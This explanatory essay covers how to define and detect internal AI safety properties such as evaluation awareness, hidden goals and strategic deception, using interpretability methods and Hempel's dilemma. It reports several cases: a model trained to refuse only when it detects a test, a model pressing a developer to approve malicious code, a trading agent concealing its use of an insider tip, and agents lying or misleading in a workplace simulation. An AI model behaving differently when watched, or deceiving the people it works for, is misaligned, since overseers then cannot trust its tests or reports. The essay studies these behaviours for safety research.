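# How to define the internal properties of AI systems that matter for safety

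## What an internal safety property is and what defining one involves

An internal safety property is a fact about how an AI system works inside that matters for whether the system is safe. Examples would be pursuing a hidden goal, or recognising a safety test and behaving better because of it. Developers judge their systems mostly by setting tasks and reading the answers. Interpretability researchers study the computation that produces those answers, and many hope to find deception or hidden goals there directly. Defining what would count as finding them has to come first, and it is hard. It involves philosophy of mind and the theory of measurement as much as machine learning.

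### Two models with the same test results

Suppose a company tests two language models (neural networks that produce text) with ten thousand requests, some of them harmful. The models give identical answers and refuse everything they should. One, the steady model, refuses because it follows its instructions wherever it runs. The other, the switching model, refuses because something in the requests marks them as a test, and it would have complied without that mark. Another thousand requests of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, because those requests would carry the same mark.

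Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, simulated a toy version in which an agent had to cross a ten-by-ten grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always lined the bridge in the test layouts, but appeared only half the time in the layouts representing real use. One agent avoided lava everywhere. Another took the safe path when guardrails filled more than 0.9 of the relevant space and a risky short cut otherwise. In 100,000 runs per setting, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in tests and 0.024% of the time in use, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in tests and 48.381% of the time in use.

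The toy example illustrates a theorem that no way of scoring a test can distinguish two models that behave alike on everything the test can contain and differ elsewhere. The theorem is close to a truism because it assumes that such a pair exists, and it leaves open whether real training produces one. Santos-Grueiro took Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and trained it further to output "refuse" when an opening instruction announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. It did so every time on new prompts. Anyone with a single graphics card can therefore build a model that switches like this. Because Santos-Grueiro trained the switch in on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often one arises when nobody trains for it.

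XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which Anthropic's model pressed a real developer to approve malicious code during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested.

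One remedy is to stop tests from giving themselves away. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and behaviour in use can drift apart:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the information that the model's input carries about which setting it is in. If I is zero, V is zero, because a model that cannot distinguish the settings cannot behave differently in them. But if I = 1 means that the input fully reveals the setting, an I of only 0.02 still allows V to be 20 percentage points.

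The other remedy is to examine the models' internal computations. The steady model and the switching model would answer differently once the mark was gone, so their computations must differ somewhere, and that difference may be detectable even while they give the same answers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) strengthens the case for this approach, because it reports pre-deployment tests indicating that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. But Santos-Grueiro cautions that it is still an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to lasting good conduct and not to a shortcut that happens to work in the test.

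### What there is to look at

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers set during training, often billions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so nobody knows beforehand what any of them is for.

A single artificial neuron, which contributes one activation, tends to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Early researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. Because it didn't, researchers turned to features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that researchers take to stand for one concept.

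A network with only three activations is enough to show what a direction is. If prompts from tests produce activations of (3, 1, 4) on average and ordinary prompts produce (1, 1, 2), the difference is (2, 0, 2), which points the same way as (1, 0, 1). Multiplying a prompt's activations by the matching numbers in (1, 0, 1) and adding the results gives its score along that direction. The test average scores 3 + 4 = 7 and the ordinary average scores 1 + 2 = 3. A new prompt with activations (4, 6, 2) scores 4 + 2 = 6, which is closer to the test average, even though its third activation equals the ordinary average. Its second activation doesn't affect the score because it is multiplied by 0. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but the calculation is the same.

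With a cut-off at 5, this sum becomes a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict whether a labelled property is present. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it detects only properties its makers already had in mind. It also detects correlations, so a high score means that the activations carry information about testing, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that the network may not use that information at all.

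A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to represent the first network's activations as a few active features from a very large set, and then to reconstruct the activations from those features. The set has to be large because networks seem to store more features than they have activations. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once. The reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on activations reconstructed by an autoencoder with 16 million features, and the model predicted text no better than one trained with a tenth of the computation.

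A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers look for circuits by changing a model's activations and checking how its output changes. For example, they might run a model on "the capital of Italy is", save the activations, and copy one of them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that part of the network affects which country the model answers for. This kind of experiment tests what a part does, which a probe cannot do.

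Interpretability papers use "feature" both for a part of a network, such as a floppy-ear detector, and for what that part detects, such as a dog's floppy ear. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the pattern in the network and "content" for what the pattern stands for. The distinction matters in safety work because a "deception feature" may be a pattern that responds to deception in the text the model reads, so finding it active does not mean that the model is deceiving anyone.

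### Property, definition, measure and detector

The claim that a probe "detects test awareness" involves four separate things: a property, a definition, a measure and a detector. The property is a fact about the model, regardless of what anyone thinks of it, and researchers call it the target when they try to find it. The definition specifies what the property is. The measure is the test researchers use to judge whether the property is present in a given case. The detector is a tool, such as a probe, that should quickly reproduce the measure's results on new cases.

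Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make similar distinctions for AI evaluation in general. They borrow these from social scientists, who have spent over fifty years measuring contested concepts such as democracy and ideology. Their scheme starts with a broad background idea, followed by an explicit definition, then instruments, then the resulting numbers. They want to keep the steps separate so that people who could not join a debate about how well the instrument works can still debate what it should measure.

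Applied to the switching model, the separation looks like this:

| | In the example | A mistake here |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Signs of a test change what the model does | Researchers look for mere recognition of tests, which the steady model may share |
| Definition | The model represents the situation as a test, and this changes its answer | The definition requires a written remark about testing, so a model that switches silently falls outside it |
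| Measure | Reword the signs of a test and see whether the answer changes | The rewording misses the sign that matters, and a switching model counts as steady |
| Detector | A probe trained on the measure's verdicts | The probe learns the layout of the training prompts and fails on other layouts |

A bad detector is the easiest of these mistakes to catch, because it disagrees with known labels on new prompts, and better training data may fix it. A bad measure tends to disagree with another measure of the same thing. For example, Santos-Grueiro's altered Llama model switched every time with the original opening instructions. With reworded instructions of the same meaning, it answered "refuse" in 458 of 1,440 cases meant as evaluation and 501 of 1,440 meant as deployment, and nearly always gave neither label in the rest. A researcher who had only the reworded instructions would have concluded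 that announcing a test made little difference to this model.

A bad definition is harder to notice, since a measure and a detector built on it will both be consistent with it. To expose the fault, somebody has to present a case and argue that the definition gets it wrong; more data will not help. If researchers have picked the wrong property, the definition, measure and detector may all work as intended and still have no bearing on safety.

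Anthropic's own assessments separate the definition of a property from its measurement. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's definition of evaluation awareness requires that a model internally treat the situation as a test and that this shape a real choice. To measure it, an investigator reviews the transcript with interpretability tools, then a judge assigns a score from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counts as evaluation awareness. One could accept the definition and still think the cut-off is in the wrong place. Requiring an effect on a choice is also a decision about which property matters. Under Anthropic's published principles, its models may notice a test but should behave the same whether or not they are being tested, so noticing alone is not a fault.

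### What a definition has to do

For safety work, a definition has to settle whether a given existing system has the property, and one that doesn't suffers from indeterminacy. Researchers cannot check a detector without cases they can label with confidence, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider the shortage of such cases the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. One of their examples is a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model may be trying to mislead Alice, but they think it is more likely to be only producing a trained response.

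A definition also has to cover the dangerous cases, including those nobody has seen yet. Every definition describes its target using some set of concepts, which is its vocabulary. Networks do not always work in concepts that people would have thought of. For example, a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face used a method from wave analysis, which researchers understood only afterwards. A definition is incomplete if its vocabulary cannot express some important instances of the property.

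A definition should also exclude harmless cases. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) imagine three circuits that each withhold information the model has. One hides the ability to write malware when it detects regulators at work. Another suppresses the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from a user with sharp chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. If deception is defined as concealing information, all three circuits count as deceptive, and a developer who acted on that definition would remove two circuits worth keeping. How much this matters depends on what the definition is used for. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a crude method which flags both the recognition of deception and its causes can still help to catch the causes, if someone follows up the flags. Such a method would be a poor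 basis for deciding what to remove from a model.

Finally, a definition should remain valid as systems change. Suppose a team defines refusal as the activity of a particular feature in a particular sparse autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. Training the autoencoder on different data could therefore leave the team's definition with nothing to refer to, even if the model stayed the same. A new model would raise the same problem on a larger scale. The demands also conflict with each other, because the concepts that yield clear verdicts today may be too few for later systems.

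### Three levels of description

People can describe the same system in psychological, algorithmic or physical terms, and a definition has to use at least one of these. The idea of separate levels comes from a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Marr's highest level concerns the problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns what carries out those steps. For bird flight, the highest level covers the aerodynamics that constrains every bird, the algorithmic level covers how different species flap and soar, and the implementation level covers the muscles and feathers of the individual bird. One algorithm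 can also have several implementations. In an example from *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a program on a MacBook, another on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand can all carry out the same algorithm.

Safety researchers often start by describing what the system believes, wants or notices. Like Marr's highest level, these psychological terms leave the procedure open. But Marr's highest level describes the problem to be solved, while a belief is supposed to be a state inside the system that helps cause its behavior.

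The lava agent can illustrate all three. In psychological terms, it thinks it is being tested and acts cautiously. In algorithmic terms, it computes the density of guardrails, compares the result with 0.9 and picks a route. In physical terms, numbers in a computer's memory change in a certain order. Few people would say that such a simple program has thoughts, and Santos-Grueiro notes that this kind of switching doesn't require human-like intent. With a large language model, the psychological description is harder to either dismiss or confirm.

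For networks, "physical" usually means the weights and activations, and rarely the chips that store them. The boundary between the physical and algorithmic levels is not sharp. Ku and colleagues list circuits and sparse autoencoders under implementation, although a description of a circuit also says what steps the network takes, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) treats methods for explaining models as working on both levels. Williams and colleagues don't see this overlap as a problem. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels in another, and neither explanation is the only correct description of the mechanism.

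## The choice between today's concepts and a future science

A definition at any level of description depends on concepts, and the concepts researchers apply to neural networks are still changing. Philosophers have had the same trouble defining "physical" for decades. Their argument, known as Hempel's dilemma, is that basing a definition on current science is risky, while basing it on future science is unhelpful.

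### Hempel's dilemma

Physicalism is the view that everything, including pains and beliefs, is physical or depends on something physical. Physicalists usually define physical things as the things that physics describes.

Daniel Stoljar, in *Hempel's Dilemma*, traces to Otto Neurath of the Vienna Circle the doctrine that every statement means the same as some statement in the language of physics. In 1980, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel asked which physics this meant. Eighteenth-century physics could not supply the language, because it contained terms like "caloric fluid", a substance that scientists once identified with heat but that does not exist. Hempel thought contemporary physics could not supply it either, because it would change too.

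Hempel's passage left out future physics, which Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor (1990) addressed in *There is No Question of Physicalism*. They considered the claim that a science is physical if it reduces in principle to physics. If "physics" means present physics, no later extension of physics would count as physical, and nobody believes that. If it means future physics, the claim is circular, because nobody could say which sciences are physical without first knowing what that future physics has to cover, which the claim was supposed to settle.

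The dilemma also affects physicalism as philosophers now understand it. Suppose that in the next century physicists discover a new basic property that doesn't arise from any property in current physics. If "physical" means what current physics describes, the new property is not physical and physicalism is false, even though this was an ordinary discovery in physics. This problem disappears if "physical" means what a finished physics will describe, but then nobody today knows what physicalism claims. A finished physics might even include minds among its basic ingredients, which would make "the mind is physical" true, but not in the sense physicalists intended.

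### A general version and a reply

Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) argue in *Hempel's Dilemma* that the dilemma applies not only to physicalism but to every theory that meets two conditions. The theory must explain what people observe, or some higher-level facts, by an underlying structure. It must also be open to change, which means that present science gives some reason to expect a replacement but does not show what it will be.

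Einstein's 1919 distinction between two kinds of theory illustrates the idea of underlying structure. Thermodynamics starts from general facts of experience, such as the absence of perpetual motion. The kinetic theory of gases explains heat by the motion of molecules, so it describes the structure beneath such facts, as the condition requires. The argument for openness to change relies partly on history. The physicist Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that the more important fundamental laws had all been discovered, and he later regretted it.

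The dilemma also applies when the underlying theory is not fundamental. If someone explains the mind by the physiology of the brain, today's physiology may be partly wrong, and it may change in unknown ways even if physics never does.

Firt and colleagues exempt from the dilemma any statement that refers to one fixed theory. "Heat is caloric" is false, but its meaning is clear. "Heat is physical" refers to no specific theory, so the dilemma applies to it. A claim that refusal in a particular model is the activity of a particular direction would also be exempt, because it has a definite meaning even if it is wrong. The dilemma arises when someone wants a definition of refusal that also holds for other models and later ones.

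Buzaglo (2024), in *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma*, replies that the dilemma has two versions, which apply to different things. The sceptical version is that scientists have abandoned their past theories about unobservable things, so they will probably abandon their present ones. Buzaglo grants that this extends to every changeable theory of underlying structure. But it does not apply to what people can observe without such a theory, such as boiling water, and Buzaglo thinks that pains and desires are more like boiling water than like quarks in this respect.

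The non-sceptical version relies on the unsolved problems of particular theories, so one has to judge it case by case. Quantum gravity, for example, is more likely to change radically than palaeontology. Buzaglo also finds future physics less mysterious on this version, because it will probably keep electrons and magnetic fields, or close analogues of them. The remaining danger is that physics will come to include minds. This threatens only views like physicalism, which try to explain one kind of thing entirely in terms of another.

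Buzaglo's reply offers a useful standard for applying the dilemma to AI. A worry based only on the fact that all science changes would count against definitions in every field, and developers could reasonably ignore it. The dilemma matters for interpretability only if there is evidence that interpretability in particular is unstable.

### Whether interpretability meets the conditions

Neither Firt and colleagues nor Buzaglo discusses interpretability, so extending the dilemma to AI means applying the two conditions from 2022 to a new case.

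Interpretability explains AI systems by their underlying structure. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as explaining what AI systems do in terms of their internal mechanisms. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, want AI researchers to adopt strategies of discovery from the life sciences, so physiology is a closer comparison than fundamental physics.

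There is also good evidence that interpretability is open to change. Its basic unit has already shifted from the neuron to the feature. Williams and colleagues note that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic" and that several foundational problems remain unsolved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that interpretability techniques require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. These criticisms are specific to interpretability rather than true of science in general, so the field also meets Buzaglo's stricter standard.

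Buzaglo's reassurance about the future carries over less well to neural networks. A physicist can be fairly confident that physics will still include electrons after its next revolution, but the same confidence about the features of a sparse autoencoder would be harder to defend. The danger of absorption mostly disappears, though, because safety researchers never promised to explain beliefs and goals by something else. They would have no reason to mind if a later science of networks took "belief" or "goal" as basic terms.

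### The argument for safety properties

Applied to internal safety properties, the dilemma has four premises:

1. A definition of an internal safety property needs a vocabulary.
2. That vocabulary is either today's or a later science's.
3. Today's vocabulary probably cannot express some dangerous instances of the property.
4. Nobody yet knows the later science's vocabulary.

If all four are true, any definition is either probably incomplete or indeterminate. Each of them is open to an objection.

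A definition could point to examples instead of describing a property in a particular vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conception of this kind, on which a physical property is the sort of property that rocks and planets have. Deception could similarly be defined as whatever internal feature agreed cases of deception share. Such definitions rest on assumptions about the examples that may prove false. AI researchers also have few agreed cases, and they would still need some vocabulary to say which shared feature they meant, since deceptive models might have a great deal in common besides deception.

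The choice may not be only between today's concepts and those of a future science. Stoljar rejects a similar premise about physics, that what is physical must be defined by either current physics or a true and finished one. Medieval physicists thought that a stone keeps moving after it leaves the hand because the thrower has given it "impetus". Nothing has impetus, so it will appear in neither theory. Yet Stoljar thinks it is plainly a physical property, and concludes that no single theory, present or future, can define what is physical. The definition would have to refer to a kind of theory that includes medieval physics, and Stoljar leaves open what kind that is.

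Replacing "a later science's" with "not today's" would make the premise cover every possibility, but the fourth premise would then have to be that nobody knows any vocabulary except today's. Stoljar points out that people know plenty of theories that are not current, such as nineteenth-century physics.

This is the most promising objection for AI, because everyday psychology and mathematics both offer vocabularies that people already know and that don't depend on features or circuits. Buzaglo considers everyday psychology exceptionally stable, since it has changed little over millennia. Dove and Elpidorou (2020) disagree in *A Dilemma about the Mental*, arguing that the word "mental" faces its own dilemma because the current understanding of the mind is inadequate and the future one is unknown. Agreeing on what the word means would not help, just as physicalists would still be wrong if they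 all agreed that "physical" meant made of Descartes's corpuscles. Dove and Elpidorou also point out that life seemed a clear exception to materialism until biologists had a richer account of it.

Both sides of that dispute are arguing about human minds. Everyday psychology has been stable because it explains people, and it might remain stable even if it fits language models badly.

One could argue that the concepts of features and circuits are good enough for describing the dangers of present models, whatever researchers discover later. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart took a similar view of the mind. He thought current physics was good enough for the philosophy of mind because the brain is a net of nerve cells, nerve cells are ordinary matter, and physicists already understand ordinary matter well.

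This works only if present tools can detect the dangerous computations. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers could justify that a system is safe, considers the argument that no dangerous reasoning occurs anywhere inside a model, but notes that the tools might not have high enough resolution to support it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that models develop stable representations which affect their behaviour but do not fit neatly into human categories. Neither point proves that today's vocabulary misses anything dangerous. The "probably" in the premise rests mostly on how recently the field revised its basic concepts. Nobody can count the dangerous cases that today's terms leave out, because counting them would require those terms.

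We don't know what terms a future science will use, but we may already know some of the distinctions it will make. In *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, Gyenis (2025) argues that later theories of physics preserve distinctions that earlier ones made. If an earlier theory distinguishes two regions of space and time by what observably happens in them, its successor will distinguish them too, even if it describes the difference in new terms. Gyenis thinks the history of physics gives reason to expect this to continue, even though physicists keep changing their minds about what exists.

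By analogy, a later science of networks should still distinguish the steady model from the switching model, since any good theory would have to account for how differently they behave outside tests. We can therefore predict some of the distinctions a future science would draw. But this reasoning is little help when nobody has yet observed how two models differ, and those are the cases for which researchers wanted to look inside the models.

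### How AI differs from physics

Unlike physicists studying the universe, developers have the complete rules of a neural network, since they can read every weight and repeat every calculation. In that sense, they already have a complete vocabulary for describing it. They could define the difference between the steady model and the switching model by listing the weights of both, but that list would be useless for judging a third model. They still lack higher-level concepts that people can use.

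Firt and colleagues discuss a puzzle that applies here almost literally. They imagine Laplace's demon, a being that knows every low-level physical fact and can calculate whatever follows. The demon examines three objects that are all equally different from one another physically. Two of them belong to the same higher-level kind, and the third does not. Firt and colleagues ask what makes those two belong together, since no relevant physical similarity does.

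An engineer with a network's weights and enough computers is close to being such a demon. Given three networks with very different weights, two of which deceive their users, the engineer can work out how each would respond to any prompt. But the engineer may still have no rule, stated in terms of weights, that groups the two deceptive networks together and would correctly classify a fourth.

A second difference is that AI safety decisions have deadlines, which makes indeterminacy more harmful there than in philosophy. Philosophers have argued about physicalism since Neurath's time, and it does little harm if they take another century. A developer has to decide by some date whether to release a model, and a definition of a hidden goal that will become clear only when the science matures is no use for that decision.

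Incompleteness may be less of a problem for a safety definition than for physicalism. Physicalism is a claim about everything, so a single exception refutes it, whereas a definition that covers only some hidden goals can still prevent harm. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 models pursue a hidden goal, and that a definition in today's terms covers 12 of them. If researchers can apply it without error, they will catch 12 dangerous models that they would otherwise have missed. But if they treat the other 988 as safe, they will release 8 models with a hidden goal. Passing the test lowers the probability that a model has a hidden goal from 2% to about 0.8%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. An incomplete definition is therefore much better suited to flagging dangerous models than to certifying that a model is safe.

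AI systems also change faster than the things physicists study. Electrons stayed the same while physicists revised their theories of them, but developers keep building new kinds of neural network. A vocabulary that covered every dangerous case in this year's models could miss some in next year's.

### Incompleteness, indeterminacy, uncertainty and vagueness

Incompleteness and indeterminacy are easy to confuse with two more familiar problems. All four can arise over the same question, such as whether a particular model is a switching model.

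Suppose researchers define a switching model as one whose answers change when the signs of a test are removed, but they have not yet tried removing them for a particular model. Their uncertainty about whether it is a switching model is ordinary, because the definition specifies which result would count and they can find out by running the experiment.

Suppose the researchers run the experiment and 3 answers in 1,000 change. The term "switching model" is too vague to determine whether this model counts as one. Collecting more data won't settle this, but the researchers can agree on a cut-off. Models that change none of their answers, or nearly all of them, are easy to classify without one.

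To illustrate incompleteness, suppose the definition requires the model to represent its situation as a test, but the model instead responds to a mixture of tidiness, length and topic that people have no word for and that all the company's tests happen to share. Under the definition, this is clearly not a switching model. That classification is wrong for safety purposes, because the model's behavior still changes when the company tests it. Repairing the definition requires a new concept.

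A definition that relies on a future science can be indeterminate. Suppose the researchers define a switching model as one with the state that a mature science of networks will call "test awareness". Even if they knew every weight and ran every experiment, they couldn't determine today whether a model meets this definition. They would at least notice the problem. An incomplete definition is more dangerous because they couldn't tell its wrong verdicts from its right ones.

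A definition that relies on the concepts of a future science gives a developer no verdict before the release date, whether its application to the model is indeterminate or only unknown. The developer therefore does not need to take sides in the dispute over which it is. Gyenis describes the meaning of physicalism as currently indeterminate. Stoljar roughly treats the problem about future physics as one of missing knowledge. People can refer to "the actual inventor of the zip" without knowing who that was, and they can refer to the properties in a finished physics without knowing what those are. Similarly, the mature concept may already apply to the model or not, without researchers knowing which.

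### Five kinds of response

Firt and colleagues sort the philosophers' responses to Hempel's dilemma into five groups. Each has a counterpart in AI safety.

| Response | For physicalism | For internal safety properties | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current theory is good enough | Present physics covers whatever matters for the mind | Define the property by today's features and circuits | Dangerous cases may lie outside those terms |
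| Trust the future theory | A later physics will find a place for the mind | Define the property as what a mature science will identify | There is no verdict on present models |
| Define by exclusion | The physical is whatever is not mental | Treat departures from normal operation as the danger | Some departures are harmless, and some dangers are normal |
| Find fixed marks | Physics always has certain traits, such as strict laws | Find a mark that any dangerous system must show | The mark may hold only for some designs |
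| Treat it as a stance | Follow the best physics of the day | Act on the best definition of the day and revise it | The definition may drift away from the danger |

Many people who build AI trust in a future theory. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests that being able to look inside models might let people systematically block all "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to do what its developer forbids. That is a good reason to fund interpretability research, but it doesn't settle what to count as deception in the meantime.

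The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with definition by exclusion using élan vital, the life force that some biologists once believed in. It would have been neither mental nor physical, so "physical" cannot mean "not mental". Similarly, "dangerous" cannot mean "not normal", because a model may acquire an unusual skill that harms nobody. A hidden goal could also be dangerous but count as normal if the model has pursued it for as long as anyone has been recording its normal operation.

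The search for fixed marks has a more developed counterpart in philosophy, where one school holds that any physics, however much it changes, will use only a limited vocabulary of mathematics, causes and laws. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it is doubtful that this vocabulary is enough to capture mass or electrons. In AI, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) looks for safety in a system that only predicts. The paper accepts that the network might contain beliefs that its explanations cannot express, but argues that any part of the network that secretly steered the predictions would have to either show signs of agency in explanations that people can audit or keep up a coherent pattern of errors. It offers theorems meant to rule out such a pattern, and concludes that nobody has to solve the problem of reading out a model's beliefs in full.

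This would avoid the dilemma, because an error in prediction is an error whatever concepts produced it. But it depends heavily on the system being a predictor. An AI agent that acts for itself could do harm while predicting everything correctly, so checking for prediction errors would not reveal the harm.

Treating physicalism as a stance means giving up the claim that it is true. A physicalist instead resolves to accept whatever the best physics of the time includes. In *Redefining Physicalism*, Dove (2018) makes a related proposal to treat physicalism as a research programme. Firt and colleagues think that the stance, unlike the other responses, suits their general version of the dilemma as well as the original. They also see a weakness in it, because people will find it harder to commit to a theory they know has gaps.

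Developers are used to working this way. They can adopt the best available definition of deception, act on it, and replace it when a better one appears, without believing it is complete. But the encyclopedia's objection to this stance also applies here. If physicists in the year 3000 added irreducible minds to their theory, someone who followed them faithfully would accept those minds and no longer be a physicalist in any ordinary sense. Similarly, a developer who accepted whatever the latest tools labelled "deception" could end up guarding against something else. To notice the change, the developer would need some idea of deception that did not come from the tools.

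## Definitions in psychological terms: belief, goal and deception

Safety researchers mostly use everyday psychological terms to describe the internal properties they care about. But it is unclear whether words like "belief" and "goal" are precise enough to determine whether they apply to a language model.

### Why safety targets are worded psychologically

Developers and regulators both describe AI systems in psychological terms. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Anthropic report on simulated blackmail that calls models "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". Anthropic's definition of evaluation awareness refers to a model treating its situation as a test. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to consider whether a model tends to deceive people or resists changes to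 its goals.

Beliefs and goals are propositional attitudes, meaning each consists of a proposition and an attitude towards it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* explains why safety work needs to identify both. A tool that finds the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a model doesn't show whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A tool that found the whole proposition "a war has started" still wouldn't show whether the model believes it or is trying to bring it about.

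These terms also don't depend on how a system is built. People predict each other's actions from beliefs and desires without knowing anything about each other's neurons. If the same method works for AI, one definition of a hidden goal could apply to both current models and later ones built differently.

### The parts of strategic deception

In the traditional philosophical definition, a deceiver intentionally gives someone a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. In strategic deception, the false belief also serves a further goal.

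Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment that appears to contain all these parts. A model managing a simulated stock portfolio received an insider tip while the company was pressing it for better results. When it had to explain its trade to a manager, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't admit to using the tip, and then gave another explanation. If that reasoning is accurate, the model believed that the tip had prompted the trade and intended the manager to believe otherwise so that it could avoid suspicion.

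Other cases lack one of the parts, or may lack it:

| Case | Someone gains a false belief | The model believes the opposite | The model aims at the false belief | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Yes | No | No, it aims at a belief it takes to be true | No |
| Role-play that the user asked for | No | Usually | No | No |
| Saying what pleases | Often | Not necessarily | No, it only produces agreeable answers | No |
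| Misleading someone with true statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A false claim the model has talked itself into | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

*Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026) illustrates error with the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, although people on internet forums insist that it does. Suppose a model trained on those forums represents "the seahorse emoji exists" as true in the same way as "Paris is the capital of France". It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as proof. The model has then misinformed the user because it was wrong itself.

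Role-play does not deceive people who know about it, such as a user who asks for a dishonest salesman's patter. But it can be deceptive if it reaches people who don't know. If a model playing a company's assistant sends misleading emails to real customers, whether this is deception depends on what the model meant them to believe.

A model that praises every business plan may do so only because training rewarded agreement. It need not represent the plan as bad or aim to make the user believe anything in particular. Thormann, drawing on Smith and colleagues, compares this to an opossum's reflex of playing dead. The flattery would start to look strategic if the model adjusted it to what each user was likely to believe. Reflexive flattery can still do great harm, for example if an engineer asks whether a bridge design is safe, so a developer needs a separate target for it.

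The last two rows of the table describe observations from a simulated company in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026). Personal AI agents had to divide up work for Alice and Carol. Both had confided that they refused to work with Bob because of past harassment, but one of them had to work with him. Another agent kept asking for reasons, and the agents had instructions to keep private matters private.

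Of 140 agents running on models with publicly available weights, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Although nobody had told the agents to deceive, 41 of the 135 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task, and 66 misled their colleagues using only true statements. The remaining 28 did neither.

Before making their false claims, 20 of the 41 agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false. But 18 of these then argued themselves out of that doubt, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Whether those 12 satisfy the belief condition depends on when we apply it. A definition based only on what an agent believes when it sends the claim would excuse an agent for having persuaded itself. Since the agent had the correct information and recognised the conflict minutes earlier, a safety definition should probably count the earlier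 belief too.

### Definitions by behaviour alone

One way to avoid these difficulties is to define deception without mentioning the model's beliefs. Thormann discusses two such proposals. Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move its audience away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Leonard Dung counts a system as capable of deception if its behaviour causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve its goals. Dung treats goals only as a useful way of predicting what the system does, so they need not be states that help to cause its actions.

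Thormann's main objection is that both proposals count the seahorse answer as deception. Tarsney's does because a fully informed user would reject the answer. Dung's does if the model has the goal of satisfying users and convincing them with a source serves that goal. Both can also count reflexive flattery and hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a model produces without any pattern of incentives. Researchers who study strategic deception usually want to exclude all of these.

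The other objection is that a definition that mentions only behaviour gives researchers no hint about which internal states would distinguish a skilled deceiver from an honest system. If the definition mentions a belief about the listener, they know to look for such a belief inside the model.

Thormann acknowledges that neither Tarsney nor Dung was trying to define strategic deception. Tarsney also has a good reason to leave internal states out of the definition, because a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever its internal states are. Thormann agrees but expects strategic deceivers to be more dangerous, since they can adapt their methods to each listener. Tarsney's definition may well be enough for a regulator who wants to limit harm to consumers, but a developer who wants to predict how a model will behave outside its tests needs to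 know why it made a false statement.

### Logging a model's beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability, explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. Its central challenge is "thought logging", which means using facts about a network's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, to list the system's attitudes over time. In his example of a chess program, the log records the goal of winning, then a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

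The idea comes from a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. He asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could use those facts to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody knows this much about a person, but developers know almost this much about a neural network, which is one of Chalmers's reasons for optimism.

They would still need a theory that links computations to attitudes. Chalmers draws on two principles from existing philosophical theories. The information principle concerns what causes a state, so a state that reliably occurs in the presence of cats represents cats. The use principle concerns what a state does. For example, a system desires something, roughly, if its actions would bring that thing about were its beliefs true. Neither principle seems enough alone, and nobody has a complete theory.

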